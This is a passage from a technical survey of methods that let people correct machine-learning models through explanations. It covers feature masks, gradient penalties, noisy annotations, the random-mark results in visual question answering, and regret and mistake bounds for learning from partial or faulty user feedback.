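CAIPI, a program by Teso and Kersting, adds examples to the training data. For each feature the user marks, it makes c copies of the item and keeps the item's label. In each copy, it replaces the marked feature with random values, an alternative value, or the value from another training item with the same label. It then retrains the network on the enlarged data. If the user marks three features and c is 5, CAIPI adds 15 examples.

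A linear classifier shows why this works. Take two copies that differ only in the snow, with values s₁ and s₂. If the classifier gives both copies the same score, then

w_snow · (s₁ − s₂) = 0

and because s₁ and s₂ differ, the weight of the snow must be zero. In a support vector machine, this holds exactly for copies that lie on the margin, so the copies approximate a rule that the classifier must ignore the snow.

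Teso and Kersting tested the method on 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture had a grey patch in one corner, whose shade indicated the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one copy per training picture raised this to 82%, and adding more raised it above the 85% achieved by a competing method that changes the loss. The simulated user had marked every patch correctly and completely.

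Partial feedback is riskier for this method. Every copy of the wolf photograph has new pixels in place of the snow but keeps the fence and the label, so five copies give the network five more examples in which a fence goes with a wolf. If the user marks the ear by mistake, the network also learns from the copies to ignore ears. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when feedback may be noisy or incomplete. At a weight of 0.2 each, five copies would count as one ordinary example, which limits both kinds of damage but also weakens good corrections.

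### A penalty on the gradient

The competing method came from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It uses the input gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if a feature changed slightly. Training minimises

L = − Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here x_nd is feature d of item n, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to class k. The label y_nk is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and θ holds the network's weights. The mask A_nd is 1 where the user has marked a feature as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The first term rewards right answers, the second penalises the squared gradient with respect to each marked feature, and the third favours small weights.

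Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients for relevant features instead. They decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be, and because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the network is far from changing its answer. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked features, because a person's marks may be imprecise and a penalty is only a soft constraint. An item without marks adds nothing to the penalty.

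The loss was tested on handwritten digits with the same kind of grey patches. The network got 96% of test digits right when there were no patches, but only 55% after training on digits whose patches gave away the answer. When the patches were marked as irrelevant, its accuracy returned to the level it had reached without patches.

Held-out data can't be used to choose the penalty's strength, λ₁, because they contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. A value ten times higher or lower made little difference, but a far higher one reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

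This rule sets the strength of a correction without any evidence that it is right. In the methods for text, other data can expose a user's mistake, but here the available labels may make a correct user look wrong. Removing the snow lowers accuracy on the held-out photographs, and removing the ear might too. Someone has to supply photographs without the shortcut before accuracy can show which correction is right.

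Correct marks can also reduce accuracy when there are few training examples. Ross and colleagues made tiny coloured pictures that could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without masks, the network always learned the corner rule. It switched to the top-row rule when about 5% of the pictures had masks on the corners, or when only 50 did if each training step included some of them. But when there were few training pictures, these masks made the network less accurate, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

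Teso and Kersting used the same pictures to test CAIPI with a simulated user. The copies had little effect on one kind of support vector machine, which spread its weights over both rules, but clearly steered another kind, which tends to use few features. A correction can only work if the model can represent the rule behind it.

### What an unmarked feature means

The penalty of Ross and colleagues is one-sided, because it lowers the gradients of marked features and ignores the rest. For the wolf photograph it is 0.8² = 0.64, all from the snow. A two-sided loss also gives the unmarked features a target. If that target is 1, the loss is

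(0.8 − 0)² + (0.5 − 1)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.49 = 1.38

and the network can reduce it by relying more on the fence.

For a third kind of loss, the user marks what is relevant. The method HINT takes this form in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022). It compares the whole explanation with the mask, so the target is 1 for marked features and 0 for the rest. The table shows the scores after one small training step with each loss, which subtracts 0.1 times the slope of the loss. It assumes that the step can change each score separately.

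| Loss | Snow (0.8) | Fence (0.5) | Ear (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, snow marked as irrelevant | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Two-sided, snow marked as irrelevant, target 1 for the rest | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Match the mask, ear marked as relevant, target 0 for the rest | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Matching the mask looks best here because it lowers the fence's importance even though the user never noticed the fence. But it assumes that she has marked everything relevant. If the wolf's muzzle is also relevant and she leaves it out, the loss pushes its importance towards zero along with the fence's. Marking only irrelevant features avoids this problem. Friedrich and colleagues argue that it is also usually easier to name a wrong reason than a right one.

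The one-sided penalty does not act on the fence, but the rest of the loss may push the network to use it. The network still has to answer "wolf", and once it can no longer use the snow, the fence may be the easiest substitute. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) presents a newer penalty and reports that it works particularly well with noisy annotations. It names as a key limitation that, when the data contain several shortcuts, a network that loses some of them can rely more on the others. The paper argues that this problem arises mainly at the stage where people identify the shortcuts and draw the masks, and that the method is effective if they do this properly. It is reasonable to expect this of specialists who can inspect the data at length, but less so of users who give partial feedback, because they are the ones who miss a shortcut.

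### Losses built for imperfect marks

Users can give vaguer feedback if they only have to say which features should count for more, not by how much. For example, if the network gives the snow a weight of 0.8 and the ear 0.3, a simple ranking loss for "the ear should count for more than the snow" is max(0, 0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5. The loss falls to zero once the ear's weight reaches the snow's, and it does not include the fence. Teso and colleagues list a ranking loss that Teso introduced in 2019 for corrections that are partial and possibly suboptimal.

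*RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) addresses three faults in the marks people draw on images. The outlines are inaccurate. The marked regions are incomplete, because people usually stop once they have marked enough to convince someone. Finally, a mark is either present or absent, whereas the network's explanation varies continuously. In one example, an annotator circles the wildflowers in a photograph of wild nature but cuts off some petals and misses one flower completely.

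Let M be the network's explanation, with a score for each pixel. F is 1 for pixels marked as relevant, C is 1 for pixels marked as irrelevant, and H = F − C. S is 1 for every marked pixel of either kind and 0 for the rest. The explanation loss is

max{0, ‖(M̂ − H) · S‖ − α} + d(M · S, h(F, C) · S)

The first part compares yes-or-no answers. M̂ is +1 where the explanation reaches a threshold and −1 where it does not, and the program looks for the threshold at which M̂ agrees with the most marks. The second part uses a distance d to compare the continuous scores with a softened version of the marks, h.

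The slack α allows for errors in the marks. Suppose the marks differ from an ideal explanation M* by α. By the triangle inequality,

‖M − M*‖ ≥ ‖M − H‖ − α

so a network that had learned the ideal explanation could still disagree with the marks by as much as α. The loss therefore ignores the first α of disagreement. Nobody knows the ideal explanation, so the developer has to choose α.

The function h softens the outline by blurring the marks. For a row of seven pixels with the middle three marked as relevant, averaging each pixel with its neighbours gives

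0 0 1 1 1 0 0 → 0 0.33 0.67 1 0.67 0.33 0

Multiplying by S then leaves 0.67, 1 and 0.67. The pixels at the edge of the mark, where the user's hand is most likely to have slipped, get a weaker target than the one in the middle. Gao and colleagues use either a fixed blur or a learned one, since annotators differ in how they draw. The learned blur is trained to reduce the same loss as the network, so it could in principle remove some disagreement by changing the targets instead of the network. Zaidan and Eisner restricted their model of the annotator for a similar reason.

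Finally, S deals with incomplete marks. The missed flower is unmarked, so the network isn't penalised for using it. But unmarked shortcuts aren't penalised either. If the user circles only the wolf, this loss doesn't directly penalise the network for using the snow, so she has to mark some irrelevant regions as well.

### Filling in the slices nobody marked

A learner can also guess the missing marks. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *DUE*, did this for CT scans, which consist of a stack of flat slices. People cannot easily outline a tumour in three dimensions, so they usually outline it on a few slices. The program fills in the others in four steps:

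1. A diffusion model, a network that generates images from random noise, draws the missing outlines between two marked slices.
2. It repeats this several times, and the variance between its attempts serves as a measure of uncertainty for each point.
3. The program converts high uncertainty into a low weight. A second, faster network learns to predict the uncertainty, because repeating the first step for every scan would take too long.
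4. It multiplies the filled-in marks by their weights and trains the classifier to match the result.

As Zhao and colleagues write their objective, the weight multiplies the mark rather than the penalty. Suppose the program marks a point as part of the tumour but gives this guess a weight of 0.2. The target becomes 0.2, as if doubt about the point meant that it mattered little. If the classifier's explanation scores the point at 0.5, training therefore lowers the score. If the weight multiplied the penalty instead, training would still raise the score towards 1, but the point would have less influence.

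The tests covered pancreatic tumours, with only 20 training scans, and lung nodules. The table shows averages over five runs. ROC-AUC is the percentage of cases in which the classifier ranks a random scan with the disease above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50. Overlap compares the explanation with the doctors' marks. HAICS and GRADIA are earlier methods that match the marks directly.

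| Method | Input | Pancreas, ROC-AUC | Lung, ROC-AUC | Pancreas, overlap | Lung, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICS | Middle slice | 76.4 ± 10.3 | 62.3 ± 14.2 | 33.6 | 26.8 |
| GRADIA | Middle slice | 76.4 ± 11.6 | 58.4 ± 12.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| RES | Middle slice | 77.9 ± 11.0 | 65.8 ± 17.4 | 35.5 | 28.5 |
| Labels only | Whole scan | 96.8 ± 4.2 | 97.6 ± 0.4 | 38.8 | 14.3 |
| Labels and direct matching | Whole scan | 96.5 ± 5.4 | 96.6 ± 1.8 | 36.9 | 31.5 |
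| DUE | Whole scan | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 98.6 ± 0.4 | 51.2 | 33.3 |

Matching the marks directly gave slightly worse predictions than using no marks. The drop was small compared with the variation between runs, but the marks didn't help. DUE did better on both tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether it gained from filling in the slices or from weighting them, because no version did one without the other.

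RES outperformed the two older methods, though by much less than the variation between runs. The large gap between RES and DUE is weak evidence of how well either copes with faulty marks, because RES was given one slice of each scan and ran with α set to 0.001, which left it almost no slack. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which describes a tool built on RES, likewise reports that RES had outperformed HAICS and GRADIA in benchmarks. It adds that no human participants had tested techniques of this kind in their own workflow.

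### Half a patch, or the wrong pixels

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on images of digits and clothing with grey patches, using complete masks, incomplete masks that covered only the top half of the relevant region, and arbitrary masks. The arbitrary masks marked a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, where there was neither a patch nor part of the object, so they were useless but should have been harmless.

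Three of the methods apply the penalty of Ross and colleagues to different types of explanation. RRR uses input gradients, RRR-G uses Grad-CAM, a coarser map from inside the network, and RBR uses influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training examples. CDEP penalises the measured contribution of the marked region. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, from an uncorrected network that scored 78.9% on digits and 58.3% on clothing.

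| Method | Digits, complete | Digits, half | Digits, arbitrary | Clothing, complete | Clothing, half | Clothing, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
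| CAIPI | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete feedback works nearly as well as complete feedback and that the methods are generally robust. The results on digits mostly support this, but those on clothing support it less. On clothing, half a mask gave RRR about three-quarters of its full benefit, RBR about half and CAIPI about an eighth. CAIPI did badly because its copies still contained the lower half of the patch, with the label unchanged, and the original pictures stayed in the training data. HINT's clothing results are hard to attribute to the content of the marks, since half a mask helped a great deal and a complete one did nothing.

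RRR did surprisingly well with half a mask, since the lower half of the patch has the same shade and the penalty does not apply to it. This may be because this kind of network processes neighbouring pixels with the same filters, so making it less sensitive to the top half also makes it less sensitive to the bottom half. If so, we can learn little from the test about the fence, which is a separate shortcut elsewhere in the picture.

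The methods differ more clearly when the masks are arbitrary. RRR and CAIPI hardly changed, as they should. RBR's accuracy fell to 21% on clothing, where guessing would give about 10%, and Friedrich and colleagues presume that its training had collapsed. CDEP gained almost as much on digits from arbitrary masks as from correct ones, so the location of the marks evidently had little to do with its success, and Friedrich and colleagues say that it fails this sanity check. CDEP looks like the most robust method if one compares only half masks with complete ones.

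None of these masks covered any of the digit or garment, so the table shows the effect of useless marks but not of harmful ones. Painting over the wolf's ear by mistake is worse feedback than marking an arbitrary rectangle at the edge of the picture.

RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the patches, while CAIPI needed considerably more. Most methods could also repair a network that had already trained for 50 rounds on the shortcut, but CDEP and RBR could not.

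A penalty may also remove a fault from the explanation more completely than from the network. On digits, Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the patch each explanation highlighted. RRR reduced this from 23% to zero when measured with input gradients, the explanation it penalises, but only from 60% to 32% when measured with LIME. RRR's test accuracy had fully recovered, so LIME may have overstated the remaining fault in this case. Without a clean test set, nobody could tell which explanation was more accurate.

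### Loose boxes

Drawing a box around an animal is quicker than tracing its outline, but the box takes in some of the background. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) compared two losses as the boxes became coarser. The L1 loss compares the explanation with the box pixel by pixel. The Energy loss looks only at the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the box:

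share = positive attribution inside the box / all positive attribution

Coarser boxes made the results steadily worse with the L1 loss and had essentially no effect with the Energy loss. The formulas suggest that this is because the Energy loss depends only on the share of the explanation inside the box, while the L1 loss also penalizes low scores anywhere in the box. Suppose the explanation gives 0.6 to the wolf, 0.1 to some snow inside the box and 0.3 to the fence outside it. The share inside the box is 0.7, and the network can raise it to 1 by moving the fence's 0.3 to the wolf. The L1 loss would still penalize the low score on the snow, and a looser box contains more snow.

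The Energy loss tolerates a box that is too large because it doesn't constrain which pixels the network uses inside it. For the same reason, it can't correct a network that relies on the snow between the wolf's legs. If the box is too small or misses a second wolf, the loss penalises the network for using relevant pixels.

Boxes on 1% of the images raised the share significantly, and boxes on 10% worked about as well as boxes on all of them. The share measures where the explanation points, and the Energy loss trains the network on it directly, so a high share doesn't by itself show that the predictions became more accurate.

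### When random marks work just as well

The most serious challenge to the whole approach came from research on networks that answer questions about pictures. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that had improved accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on a test called VQA-CPv2. The usual answer to a type of question differs between this test's training and test data, so a network that has learned to answer "yellow" whenever a question asks about a colour will do badly.

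HINT and SCR (self-critical reasoning) both train the network to rely on regions that people consider important. The original version of HINT penalises the network if the order of the regions' influence on the right answer differs from the order of their importance to people. SCR penalises it mainly if an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one.

Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods on people's marks and on three kinds of bad marks. The first kind reversed the human scores, so the least important region became the most important. The second assigned random scores, and the third drew new random scores in every round of training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

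| Marks | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

The kind of mark made no significant difference to test accuracy. Networks trained on different marks were right and wrong on mostly the same questions, with about 90% overlap. All of them did worse on the training data than the network trained without marks. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss disrupted what the network had memorised about typical answers, which happens to help when the typical answers change.

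They checked this by replacing the marks with a loss that pushed the score of every possible answer towards zero, whether the network was right or wrong. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the data, the network reached 48.9% accuracy. On a second data set, where the typical answers stay the same, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy whichever marks they used.

With human marks, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions more often than with the other marks. But this was true of only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, and accuracy did not improve.

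A method that keeps its accuracy as its marks get worse may be good at extracting the truth from noisy feedback, or it may never have used the feedback. CDEP's results on the digits fit the second explanation. Researchers can distinguish the two only by testing marks that contain no information and showing that they don't help. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training data, since it should not fall much if the network has learned to rely on the right parts of the input. Ross and colleagues had noted in 2017 that penalising every gradient can improve a network without any knowledge of which features matter.

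*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that such experiments use flawed data. To find the objects that matter for a question, researchers often pick whatever the program has detected near a reference location, even if the detection shows something else. In GQA, another collection of questions about pictures, this method marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant. Matching by content marked only 2.6, so more than half of the original 5.4 were irrelevant. The paper also argues that many test questions can't be answered by looking in the right place, because the relevant object is missing from the network's input.

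If the good marks were already that noisy, it is less surprising that random marks did equally well. The reply gives a reason to repeat the comparison with better marks, but it doesn't explain how random marks could produce a gain of 8 points. Shrestha and colleagues' account does explain it. They don't reject the general idea, and they call for artificial data in which the relevant regions are known for every question.

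In tests with a known shortcut, the content of the marks clearly mattered. Correct masks raised RRR's accuracy by 20 points on digits and 31 on clothing, while arbitrary masks raised it by only 3 and 1. Results may differ between tasks because a grey patch is easy to mark exactly and removing it solves the whole problem, while few questions about a picture depend on one region that everybody would mark.

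### Marking what the network uses now

In most of these experiments, the learner received its masks before training began. A person who corrects a network as it learns can also respond to faults that appear only after her first correction. Friedrich and colleagues found such a case in photographs of skin lesions, some of which showed coloured patches next to the lesion. Penalising the patches made the networks rely on them less, according to most of the explanations, but no method raised test accuracy above the original 88.4%. The new explanations then highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible shortcut that the researchers had not known about.

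In the same way, the user who overlooked the fence may notice it once the snow has faded from the explanation. *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance* (Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand, 2026) uses this kind of exchange. During training, the expert looks at the current explanation and marks a few points where it highlights something irrelevant. The learner uses these points to approximate the full mask. With a simulated expert, this method matched or exceeded the accuracy and explanation quality of methods that had the correct masks from the start, and it took fewer interactions. A few points at the right moment can therefore replace a complete mask, at least when a program chooses them. A human expert may mark a relevant feature, such as the ear, by mistake.

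## What can be proved about learning from small or faulty corrections?

A theorem covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, whereas an experiment shows only that a method worked for particular users on particular data. A theorem can therefore show how many mistakes a learner will make and how much each wrong correction adds to that number. It applies to a user only if they behave as the assumptions require.

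| Model | What the user does | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive learning | Returns something slightly better than what the program showed her | Search rankings, recommendations and translations |
| Partial correction | Fixes one wrong part of an answer, or accepts all of it | Structured answers, such as a family tree of species |
| Discriminative feature feedback | Gives the right label and names a feature that separates two items | Explanations |
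| Explanation constraints | Says what the explanation should look like on some items | Explanations |

Coactive learning and partial correction carry over to explanations only if the explanation itself is the thing the user corrects.

### A slightly better answer

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied users who improve on a result without finding the best one. Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, repeats four steps:

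1. The program receives a context x, such as a search query.
2. It shows the object y that scores highest under its current weights w.
3. The user returns an object ȳ that she prefers.
4. The program adds φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y) to w, where φ lists an object's features.

The theory assumes that an object's value to the user is U(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y), where w* is a set of weights the program is never given.

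Suppose the sorter shows Alice the two words it ranks as the best signs of a sports message, "Monday" and "room". She values "hockey" at 3, "puck" at 2 and each of the displayed words at 0 (the numbers are invented), so the best pair is worth 5. She replaces "Monday" with "puck", which raises the pair's value from 0 to 2 and closes 40% of the gap to the best pair. The program raises the weight of "puck" by 1 and lowers that of "Monday" by 1.

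Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback α-informative if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)] − ξ

where y* is the best object, α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the slack ξ makes up for any shortfall. Alice's correction satisfies this with α = 0.4 and no slack. If she had put in a misleading word worth −1, the pair's value would have dropped to −1, and the same α would need a slack of 3.

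The average regret is the average gap in value between the best object and the one shown. After T rounds,

average regret ≤ (1/αT) Σ ξ_t + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R limits the length of φ. The proof compares two quantities. The program always shows the object it scores highest, so a correction never points in the direction of its current weights, and the length of w grows to at most 2R√T. But w·w* equals the total value that the user's corrections have added. This total can't exceed ‖w*‖ times the length of w, so the average improvement per round must shrink. Since each improvement closes at least a fraction α of the gap, apart from slack, the average gap shrinks too.

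The table sets R‖w*‖ to 1. The last column gives the floor that remains after any number of rounds if the average slack is 0.02.

| α | Rounds for a bound of 0.1, without errors | Floor with average slack of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 0.20 |

Closing a tenth of the gap instead of all of it multiplies the number of rounds by 100, because T is proportional to 1/α². With errors, the bound for α = 0.1 never reaches 0.1. The program doesn't need to know α. The theorem holds for every α at once, so the same user's corrections can be analyzed with a smaller α, which requires less slack. A correction that makes things worse needs some slack for any α.

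These bounds describe the worst case. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users who re-ranked web pages, the regret for α = 0.1 was far less than ten times the regret for α = 1, because many corrections were better than the minimum required. In a film recommendation test where the simulated user always returned the worst film that still met the requirement, regret fell much faster with a higher α.

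### Do real users improve things?

To check the assumption, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students answering questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the ranking, and compared the new ranking with the old one using relevance judgements from five people. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the ranking had not changed. The pattern held even for students who had unknowingly received Google's results in reverse order.

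Deliberate corrections may be less reliable once a model is good. In the face experiments of Pesenti and colleagues, participants closed about 65% of the gap on wrong boxes but lowered the score of correct boxes by 0.20. A correct box has no gap to close, so this loss is all slack. If nearly every box were correct, the floor would be about 0.20/0.65, or 0.31, on a scale where a perfect box scores 1. This calculation is only illustrative, because overlap with a face is not a weighted sum of features.

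*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013), by Raman, Joachims and colleagues, shows that coactive algorithms can become unstable and ineffective when feedback has substantial bias and noise. It proposes showing users slightly altered results, which substantially outperformed existing methods in a live search-engine study. In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014), Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli studied experts who can make only small, local improvements. They proved bounds on the expert's average effort and found the perceptron quite effective in practice.

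The theorem would show that the word lists become more valuable to Alice, but not that the sorter files more messages correctly, which is what she wants. Correct filing also depends on whether the lists are faithful and whether her preferred words predict the folder.

### Faster bounds and stricter assumptions

In the worst case, no coactive algorithm can make average regret fall faster than 1/√T. The proof introduces a new feature in every round, so the user's feedback never helps with later rounds. Faster learning is possible when the number of features is fixed.

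*Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) proves a regret bound that also covers users who choose suboptimal options, with a term that grows with the total amount by which their choices fall short of the best ones. In its simulations, however, measured regret tended to fall as the choices got worse, because regret there compares the recommendation with the user's choice, and a poor choice is easier to match. Low regret in these simulations therefore doesn't show that the user got good recommendations.

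Other recent results assume more of the user. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) assumes that every choice the user returns is among the best available, which would rule out Alice's swap of "Monday" for "puck". *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a theory of learning from people's edits to a language model's text, assumes that the probabilities of a user's edits satisfy a particular equation and that the user always has some minimum chance of producing the best response.

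Some fast algorithms treat each choice as a hard constraint and rule out all the weights that conflict with it. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out that a suboptimal choice can then rule out the user's true weights. The preference perceptron moves its weights only one step after each correction, so later corrections can move them back.

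### One part of the answer at a time

In *Learning from partial correction*, Dasgupta and Luby (2017) consider an answer with c parts. In their example, a biologist sees a family tree of six species, taken from a much larger tree that the program is learning. She accepts the small tree if it is right and otherwise states one fact that it gets wrong, such as that dolphins and whales belong in a cluster without zebras. The program then chooses any model consistent with all her feedback so far and shows her another random set of species.

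An explanation fits this model if each of its parts has a correct value. Suppose the sorter shows Alice five words, each marked as relevant or irrelevant to Sports. She corrects the mark on "Monday" but overlooks the wrong mark on "room". The learner infers nothing about "room" from her silence. But if she accepts the whole list, the learner treats all five marks as correct.

Alice's choice of what to fix affects how fast the program learns. Suppose the program marks a message as important if its score is above a cutoff, which starts at 1. Alice considers every message important, but the program shows her ten messages with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and marks none of them. If she corrects the lowest-scoring message first, the program learns from that one correction that the cutoff must be below 0.1. If she sees the same ten messages each time and always corrects the most glaring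 mistake, the highest-scoring message still unmarked, the cutoff is still close to 0.6 after five corrections.

With randomly drawn messages, Dasgupta and Luby's formulas give the following average reduction in the cutoff from one correction.

| Current cutoff | One message shown | Four shown, highest error fixed | Four shown, lowest error fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
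| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.163 | 0.306 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

Early on, the program learns less from a fix to the most obvious of four errors than from a correction to a randomly chosen message. Later, a screen rarely contains more than one error, so the choice hardly matters.

The corrections are also a biased sample, because errors that Alice finds less striking appear in them less often. Dasgupta and Luby prove that the program nevertheless learns, even if the user deliberately picks the least helpful error every time. With probability at least 1 − δ, it reaches a model that gets at least a fraction 1 − ε of whole answers right within

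2c (2 ln(|H|/δ)/ε + 1) rounds

where |H| is the number of candidate models. For a million candidates, five parts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,400 rounds. The textbook bound for a user who corrects all five parts every time is about 170. Part of the difference comes from the proof technique, but Dasgupta and Luby also construct cases where the number of rounds has to grow in proportion to c/ε.

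The proof works because the user cannot avoid correcting an error forever. She can skip "room" only while the same screens contain other errors. Once the program has learned those, she must either correct "room" or accept an answer that gets it right. Feedback therefore eventually reaches every part often enough to eliminate each bad model.

All of this assumes that every correction and every acceptance is right. A single wrong correction permanently eliminates the true model, and about a fifth of the Enron students' folder corrections were wrong. The theorem also assumes that the program shows random items, but many explanatory learners select the items they are least certain about.

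*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) allows for user errors. The user sees a complete model and either accepts it or points out a specific mistake. She needs to be right only with some probability above one half, and her wrong answers can be arbitrarily bad. The algorithm resembles a standard method that lowers the weight of models that conflict with an answer instead of deleting them. The Enron students would meet the accuracy requirement on average, but the guarantee also requires each answer to be independently likely to be right, which rules out a fixed bias such as Alice's against names. The user would also have to review the whole model, which Dasgupta and Luby consider impractical when the model is large or hard to understand.

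### A feature that separates two items

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) designed the model in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* for explanations. The program explains a prediction by pointing to a similar item it has already seen. For example, it calls a seahorse a mammal because the seahorse resembles a horse. The user replies that the seahorse is a fish and names a feature that separates it from the horse, "lives in water". The feature need not separate all fish from all mammals.

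The theory assumes that the items form m hidden groups, each with a single label. For any two groups with different labels, some feature must be true of every item in one group and no item in the other. The user has to name a feature of this kind.

For Alice's mail, the algorithm could work like this:

1. The first message is a project agenda, so Project becomes the default folder.
2. Bob writes "Hockey tonight?" No rule applies, so the program predicts Project and shows the agenda. Alice answers "Sports, because it mentions hockey", which creates the rule "hockey → Sports".
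3. A colleague moves a project meeting to avoid a hockey game. The rule predicts Sports and the program shows Bob's message. Alice answers "Project, because it mentions a meeting", and the rule becomes "hockey and no meeting → Sports".

The program makes at most m² mistakes, where m is the number of groups. Each mistake adds one condition to a rule, and each condition added to an existing rule permanently excludes at least one wrong group, so no rule has more than m conditions. A rule always matches every item in the group it started from, so the program never creates two rules for the same group. There are therefore at most m rules with at most m conditions each, which gives the limit of m². With ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, and in the worst case the program makes at least 36.

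The bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which is useful for text with thousands of different words. Rules of this kind can also be computationally intractable to learn from labels alone. In one test on 101 animals with 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before it had learned all seven classes. No person took part; a separate program supplied the features, choosing at random among those that differed between the two animals.

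The free comments in the Enron study showed that people naturally name features, but it is harder to name one that holds for a whole group of messages, including those that haven't arrived yet. Suppose that in step 3 Alice says "because it mentions Monday". Her reason separates the two messages on her screen, but the rule becomes "hockey and no Monday → Sports", so Bob's next invitation to a Monday game goes to Project.

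### When the user breaks the rules

In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) allow up to k exceptions, items on which the user's label or feature doesn't fit the groups. A platypus could be an exception even if the user makes no mistake, because it doesn't fit simple rules about mammals.

A learner could treat exceptions as true and create more groups to fit them, but the number of groups can grow sharply. Dasgupta and Sabato give a case with d features where a single exception turns one group into at least d + 1. With 1,000 features, the old guarantee of at most m² mistakes for m groups would rise from one mistake to about a million.

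Their algorithm instead waits for repeated evidence. If at most s exceptions involve the same feature, it adds a condition to a rule only after the user has given that feature s + 1 times. It also deletes rules that become too long or attract too many unrelated corrections. It makes at most

(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes. The waiting protects the model from an occasional slip, but Alice would see the program ignore her first few corrections. Users of topic models complained about exactly this when their edits had no effect.

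*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) presents an algorithm that applies every correction immediately instead of waiting, and deletes a rule when it reaches m conditions. New rules start with no conditions, and a rule built only from valid feedback can never have more than m − 1, so a rule that reaches m must have been affected by an exception. This lowers the limit on mistakes to m(m − 1) + mk. If every group has its own label, another algorithm can remove single conditions instead of whole rules, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k.

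The table compares the limits for ten groups, assuming that all the exceptions could involve the same feature (s = k).

| Exceptions | Dasgupta and Sabato | Sabato | Sabato, one label per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 10 | 2,220 | 190 | 240 |
| 100 | 111,210 | 1,090 | 780 |

Alice's folders don't meet the condition for the last column if Sports contains both hockey invitations and messages about the pool.

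Even the improved guarantee is weak at realistic error rates. If a fixed share of messages are exceptions, the algorithm's long-run mistake rate could be up to m times that share. In the Enron study, 28% of messages were in a folder other than the owner's, and four folders require at least four groups. The bound is therefore above 100%, so it doesn't limit the mistake rate. Sabato also proves that another algorithm can reduce the mistake rate to the exception rate. But that algorithm is not computationally efficient, and with four groups it is only guaranteed to get within 10 percentage points after on the order of 256,000 messages, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

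### Richer feedback can cost more when it is wrong

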